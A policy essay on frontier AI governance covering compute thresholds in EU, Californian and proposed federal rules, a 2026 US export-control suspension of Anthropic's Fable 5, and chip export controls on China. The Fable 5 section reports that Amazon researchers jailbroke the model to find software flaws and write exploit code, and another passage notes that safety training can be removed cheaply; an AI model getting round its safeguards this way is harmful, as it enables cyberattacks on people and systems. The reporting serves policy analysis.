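The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The smaller model is below both thresholds. The larger one's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. Trained on the same data, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold.

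A developer that crosses the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce those it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights from theft. California requires less of developers over its threshold. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

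A well-funded start-up could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The $5 million compliance bill imagined earlier would add more than a third to that cost. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million.

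### Too many firms, or too few models?

Critics have called fixed compute thresholds arbitrary since the first ones were set. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and within days Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that people in the industry saw it as an arbitrary limit on the next generation of models. The order required companies to report on models above the threshold but set no limit on them.

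Critics of licensing raise a better objection, which is that a fixed threshold covers more and more developers as training gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also forecast that a moving threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

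The current numbers are smaller. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute used to train published models, had counted more than 30 models over 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. Their developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the French start-up Mistral. Very few models, including xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10²⁶, California's threshold. Because Epoch counted models rather than companies, its count shows only that at least six developers had passed the EU's threshold and at least one had passed California's. The count is a year and a half old, so both figures are probably higher now.

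Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, makes the opposite complaint in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a compute threshold will miss dangerous models. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, a year after Falcon's release. By the formula above, training the Llama model took about a fifth of the compute. Better data accounts for part of such gains. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each question, which adds little or nothing to its training compute.

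*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both thresholds. However, the estimate concerns how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same curve. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 a month later came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and coding tests.

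In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a limited use of compute thresholds. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what a developer has to do about a model. Thresholds would instead serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and tests and risk assessments would then determine the developer's obligations. They argue that no other measure regulators could use is as easy to quantify, available as early and as open to outside checks.

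I find this convincing for harmless models above the threshold. They go through some tests, and their developers can then argue for lighter treatment, as the EU's AI Act allows. I find it less convincing for risky models below the threshold, because nobody takes the closer look. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but the Commission first has to notice the model.

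Raising the compute threshold spares small firms but exempts a larger number of capable models, and lowering it covers more of both, so neither change can satisfy both groups of critics. Which way the threshold should move depends on the danger lawmakers have in mind. If they fear a particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus, it should fall as models need less training compute to gain that ability. If they mainly fear surprises from models more capable than any before, it should rise as the most capable models use more compute, because people have already had time to learn about the older ones.

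Lawmakers also disagree about who should be able to change the threshold. According to Biometric Update, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That protects developers from a hostile regulator but makes the threshold likely to become outdated. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that regulators could keep up even with that power, because a modern system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would apply the law to large AI companies instead of particular models.

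### David Sacks and the 10²⁵ line

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal safety bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Sacks criticized the bill on X the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

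Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again asked Congress for a safety law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundred times below the compute of the leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones. A Korean opinion article, OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing for the threshold, and that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size (trains it a little further for its own purposes) "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He called this obvious regulatory capture.

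The 10²⁵ figure is real, and Anthropic had published it five months earlier in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework proposed to cover developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it also set a second condition, which the published reports of Sacks's attack leave out. The developer must have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the combined test would capture only a small number of companies. A start-up with $10 million in revenue could fine-tune any open model without being covered.

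Sacks is wrong about small start-ups if the draft bill contains the same financial test as the framework. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the test as part of the framework but doesn't say whether the draft repeats it. If the draft omits the test, Sacks has found a serious fault, and the spokesperson's description was misleading.

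His claim about purpose is weaker. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal set the revenue cut-off at around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, and its later proposal set it five times as high. A company that wanted to catch as many small rivals as possible would be unlikely to have raised it. A lower compute threshold also has an ordinary safety rationale. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but worried that some powerful models would not be covered, which is Hooker's objection.

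A narrower version of the complaint still holds. Anthropic's framework would cover a challenger that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though it is well behind the leaders. California's law would not cover it. The word "eventually" in the complaint also has some basis, because the framework calls for an agency to review the criteria every year and suggests that a capability test might later replace the compute threshold. A capability test with no financial condition could reach small firms.

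Anthropic's published replies do not settle the matter. In August, before the dispute over the draft, Amodei said the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, answered critics of the draft in October. His statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, addresses four criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold. The "risk thresholds" he defends are the 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage that would let a court block a model.

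Most of the safety advocates who read the draft thought it required too little of developers. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin said it would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. Charlie Bullock, who viewed it more favorably overall, was surprised that it did not license the auditors. A bill with these faults would be a poor way to overwhelm rivals with compliance work. It looks more like the other kind of capture, in which a company accepts mild federal duties in exchange for relief from state law.

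### What revenue tests and the EU's modifier rule change

The burden on a small firm depends on more than the compute figure.

| Rule | Compute line | Financial test | A start-up that fine-tunes an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | No systemic-risk duties unless it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | No duties unless it uses that much compute itself |
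| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | No duties while it stays below both financial limits |

The one-third rule comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. For the 400-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a firm would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to use that much. A start-up that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens uses 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of that amount. Sacks's worry about fine-tuning would therefore be misplaced in Europe, even though Europe has the lower compute threshold and no financial test.

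However, the modifier rule can miss dangerous changes, because the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the risk changes. Removing a model's safety training takes very little compute, so a firm could make a model far more dangerous while staying thousands of times below the limit.

The financial test matters more for a firm that trains its own model from scratch. Europe's compute threshold could cover a start-up that spends $14 million on a single run. A financial test exempts that start-up, even as computing gets cheaper, because cheaper chips do not push a small firm's revenue over $500 million. Like the audit laws, however, it misses a dangerous model from a small developer.

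### Have thresholds changed what companies do?

No company is publicly known to have left the market, kept a model small or changed its training because of a compute threshold. EconoTimes names no company that was harmed in its account of Sacks's warning, which concerns a bill that is not law. The existing rules are also new. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

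Thresholds in other fields change behaviour. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of French firms with 49 employees, just below the 50 at which labour laws add duties. An AI developer could likewise stay just below a compute threshold. If it planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could drop a tenth of the training data, finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and lose hardly any performance. Outsiders would struggle to spot this, because their estimates of a model's compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Commission is better placed, since the AI Act lets it ask the developers of most general-purpose models how much compute they used.

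## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The United States has no law requiring frontier AI developers to have a licence, but in June 2026 the government used export law to similar effect. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

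### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

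On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to give them information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amodei then argued in several calls with officials that the problem was narrow. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what happened next. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security.

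The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, and by midnight Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

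Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions for the return in a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

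### Why a limit on foreigners shut out Americans

American export rules require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The Commerce Department can extend this requirement to one company's product by sending the company an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government does not publish it. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

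The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's staff, unless they were American citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the limit on Mythos 5 two weeks later.

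Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality. People can open an account with little more than an email address and disguise their location with cheap software. Shutting out everyone was the only sure way to comply immediately. Lutnick may have intended this. In a post collected by Backlist, a reporter covering the story wrote that Amodei told Lutnick the order meant Anthropic couldn't offer the model, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence, but Commerce had published no criteria for granting one.

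### Did export law allow it?

The legal dispute is mainly about whether a foreigner who types a question and receives an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export stretches the term considerably. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three Commerce advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under these controls, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to do so.

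Rozenshtein suggests a way for the government to get around this problem. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might count as technology even if access to the model does not. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Commerce restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

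Commerce could also appeal to *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation alone would not make ordinary use of a model an export.

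The order was also much broader than one of the provisions it was based on. It covered foreigners of every nationality, while the provision concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia.

Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein called its authority "plausible" but the facts murky. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive because it is more cautious to stop a possible export first and judge the technical merits later. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would lose, since courts give it leeway on national security.

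No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a California start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### How dangerous was the reported bypass?

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers used a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit code could do so, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

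Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this conclusion, because it wanted its product back on sale and had recently filed for a stock market listing. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

There is some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said Amazon's team asked questions "normal defenders would ask AI". More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter against the order, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports their claim that several other models had similar abilities. But the Amazon paper was not public, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

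The comparison also doesn't address all of the government's worry. Anthropic itself said the unrestricted model could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials could reasonably fear what the next jailbreak would unlock, even if the first unlocked very little. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that a British government tester had described "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would work broadly. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found one.

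Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company.

### What became of the critics' predictions

The charge of secrecy is well documented. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) showed four members of Congress from both parties still asking Lutnick what evidence he had, who had evaluated it and what would get the model restored. Some secrecy was sensible, since publishing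 a working jailbreak invites others to use it, but that is no reason to conceal the criteria for a decision or to withhold the details from the company that has to fix the fault.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI labs might become less open with the government. Anthropic instead promised officials earlier access to its models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. But Anthropic made these promises knowing the government could take its models offline again, so they are weak evidence of what other companies will share voluntarily.

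*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security specialists predicted the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. The Glasswing partners had the clearest loss, going without Mythos 5 for two weeks, or longer if they were not on the first list of American organisations. Losing Fable 5 mattered less to defenders. *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that its safeguards stopped nearly all prompts about cybersecurity, and the open letter's signatories wrote that security people had joked about the safeguards on launch day. The signatories also argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. That weakens the case for the ban, but also their own complaint, because defenders could use the other models.

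Legion's lawsuit is the best-documented customer complaint. The company said its Canadian developers had lost a tool central to their work, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. The order probably did disrupt Legion's work, but it is less likely to have threatened the company's existence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available.

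The order still affected customers after the shutdown ended, though less severely. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8, but it gave no figure for the increase. If the original jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, the filter makes the service worse for customers while preventing little harm.

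Critics also expected Anthropic's rivals to gain. R Street Institute objected that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though the same technique worked on it. The two companies were treated differently, but there are no public figures on how many customers switched, and OpenAI soon faced limits of its own. Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's reaction is evidence of hostility, but it does not establish why Commerce acted.

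The settlement might affect competition more than the shutdown did, though so far this is only a possibility. Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing. It is also drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If officials come to expect similar help from every developer, small laboratories will struggle to provide it, and large companies will have written the standard for judging their models.

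Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government never applied it that widely, so the prediction is untested. The documented effect is a delay. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and a wider release followed in July. Altman said the process was not "optimal".

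Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for the government to test models before release. The order also ruled out mandatory licensing, according to R Street. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the testing can be after what happened to Anthropic. A company that knows the government can stop its sales overnight has good reason to agree to a testing request.

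The order alarmed foreign politicians, as the critics expected. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5. R Street predicted that other countries would build their own models or find other suppliers. The politicians' speeches are not evidence that any large buyer switched, but developing a competitive model takes years, so it is too early to say that the prediction failed.

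### How much this says about a licensing law

The order gave the government the main power of a licensing regime, which is to keep a frontier model off the market. But the secrecy, the missing criteria and the nationality test all came from the use of export law, and Congress could avoid them in a licensing statute. The four members' questions are a fair list of what the statute would need, including a standard for judging danger, a chance for the company to fix the fault and a way to get the decision reversed. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

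A better procedure would not remove every drawback of a suspension. Customers lose access even when a suspension is lawful, and the FRONTIER Act's shorter suspension, of 45 days, could last more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. Officials would also still have to judge dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. A jailbreak scores low on Anthropic's proposed scale if other tools already offer the same ability. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low, but that would not show what a later one might expose.

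A right of appeal helps only if it works quickly. Legion sued eleven days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later, before any judge had ruled. An appeal that took months would not have helped Anthropic or its customers.

The order showed that the government will intervene without a licensing law, so a licensing law can no longer be judged against a market in which companies release models freely, as critics often do. Just Security argued that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders. A statute with published criteria could well be better than such orders. Unless Congress also limited Commerce's use of export law, however, a licensed company could still receive one.

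## Export controls on AI chips

Export law fits chips better than it fitted Fable 5, because a chip is a physical product that someone has to ship across a border. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in dispute and has them made in Taiwan. Critics say the controls have sped up China's own chip industry and its search for cheaper training methods, and pushed Chinese laboratories to give their models away. They also say the controls concentrate computing power in approved countries and firms, and require surveillance of the hardware.

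The controls are only partly a safety measure, since their main stated aim is national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to keep sensitive technology from being used against the United States. Many safety advocates support the controls for other reasons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so restricting chips keeps the number of frontier developers small, which could make an agreement among them easier. A lead over China could also let American companies test a model for longer without fear of being overtaken, though the controls don't require longer testing.

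### From the first rules to December 2026

| When | What changed | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful chips | Slightly weaker chips designed for China, such as Nvidia's H800 |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, which also applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Weaker chips still, and rented time on better ones abroad |
| January to May 2025 | President Biden's government announced worldwide licensing; President Trump's dropped it before it took effect | Rented chips, especially in Southeast Asia |
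| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell | H200s, for approved buyers |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Smaller amounts of rented computing power |

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that the long gap after May 2025 let data centres multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the US government now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

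The November rule measures computing power in *total processing performance*, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. The rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives a Chinese company access to a total processing performance of more than 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed earlier for each chip, 750 H100s would take nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

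Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up. None of the three had yet become law.

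### How many chips reached China

The largest published figure is for chips that mostly stayed out of China. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, but the files list the approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

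Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the three months to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips, about 11 per cent of the number approved. Another 600,000 or so H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland in bulk.

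Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since the first covers a single year and the second appears to be a running total. But SemiAnalysis relies on its own data, which outsiders cannot easily check.

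Some smuggling is beyond serious dispute. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

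Despite the leaks, Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was his company's problem and that money never had been. In a December 2025 technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a month later that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote vast amounts to research. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. These statements are somewhat more credible because they are unflattering and come from competing companies, though a shortage is also a convenient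 excuse for a weaker model.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues, found that the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it identified, and China about 15 per cent. Those clusters represented only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners of restricted chips have good reason to hide them, so the true gap between the two countries may be smaller.

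### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Chinese chipmakers are gaining on Nvidia at home. In *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Baptista and Pan give figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 per cent from a year earlier, to 678,000 AI chips. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more. Huang says the controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei.

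IDC does not say which products Nvidia's 678,000 chips were, or whether it counted smuggled ones. Given Kessler's testimony, few can have been licensed H200s. IDC's figures also measure shipments, which can differ from production. In 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, yet IDC counts more than that in the first six months alone. Old stock may explain part of the difference. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million of the silicon pieces for such chips from TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer. Huawei could therefore ship more chips for a time without any growth in China's own factories.

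It is harder to establish what would have happened without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the controls. A third round of the fund in 2024 was about as large as the first two together, which could mean that the controls made the Chinese government try harder. But ChatGPT appeared the month after the controls began, and demand for AI chips then soared worldwide. Chinese companies would have bought many more domestic chips after 2022 even without the controls.

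The effect of loosening the controls is more informative. If scarcity alone had driven Chinese companies to Huawei, many should have switched back when Washington licensed H200 sales. The companies did want the chips, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. So by 2026 China's own policy was enough to keep domestic chipmakers growing. The controls may still have mattered, since Beijing may have adopted that policy after learning from them that Washington could cut off its supply.

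Separate sales figures for the chips that Washington barred and the weaker ones it still allowed would help distinguish the effect of the controls from that of the AI boom and Beijing's industrial policy. Suppose Chinese makers' share rose by 40 percentage points among barred types and by 30 among allowed ones. The boom and industrial policy would affect both groups, so the controls would account for about 10 points. An equal rise in both would suggest that the controls added little. This comparison could understate their effect, since buyers who fear the next ban may give up chips that are still legal. Internal records of why companies switched suppliers would help show whether this happened.

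Export controls also slow China's chipmakers down. Limits on chip exports give Huawei more customers, but the United States and its allies also restrict the machines needed to make advanced chips, which makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Counting only the extra demand therefore exaggerates how much the controls backfire.

### Training with fewer chips

DeepSeek's V3 model is the usual evidence for the claim that chip scarcity led to more efficient training. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the first controls, and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does. The controls therefore led DeepSeek's engineers to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing that traffic, so that the chips wouldn't sit idle during transfers.

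Most of DeepSeek's other savings would have been useful on any chip. It used only a small part of the model for each token, a technique Google had developed years earlier, and did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. As mentioned earlier, the compute needed for training was also halving about every eight months long before the controls. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American laboratories can use them on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

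Some Chinese developers may also be less efficient than they appear. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips. If so, they used smuggled or rented hardware that outsiders did not count.

### Open weights and how far they trail

A company that runs a popular chatbot needs chips for every answer the chatbot gives. If the company publishes the model's weights instead, users can run the model on their own chips, so a laboratory with few chips can gain users it could not serve itself. Critics conclude that export controls encouraged Chinese laboratories to release open models, which some people fear will be misused.

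A shortage of chips could plausibly lead companies to release open models, but it is not necessary, since Meta and Mistral released theirs without facing any embargo. Liang said in 2024 that openness was more a matter of culture than of business and that it helped DeepSeek attract talented people. Alibaba has released many open models but kept its large Qwen3-Max closed. If a chip shortage were the main reason for openness, Alibaba would most want other people to run its largest models. Better evidence would be a laboratory that closed its models once it had enough chips, or opened them when its supply ran short.

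Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the measure. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag at four to eight months in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* and said the gap had narrowed over two years.

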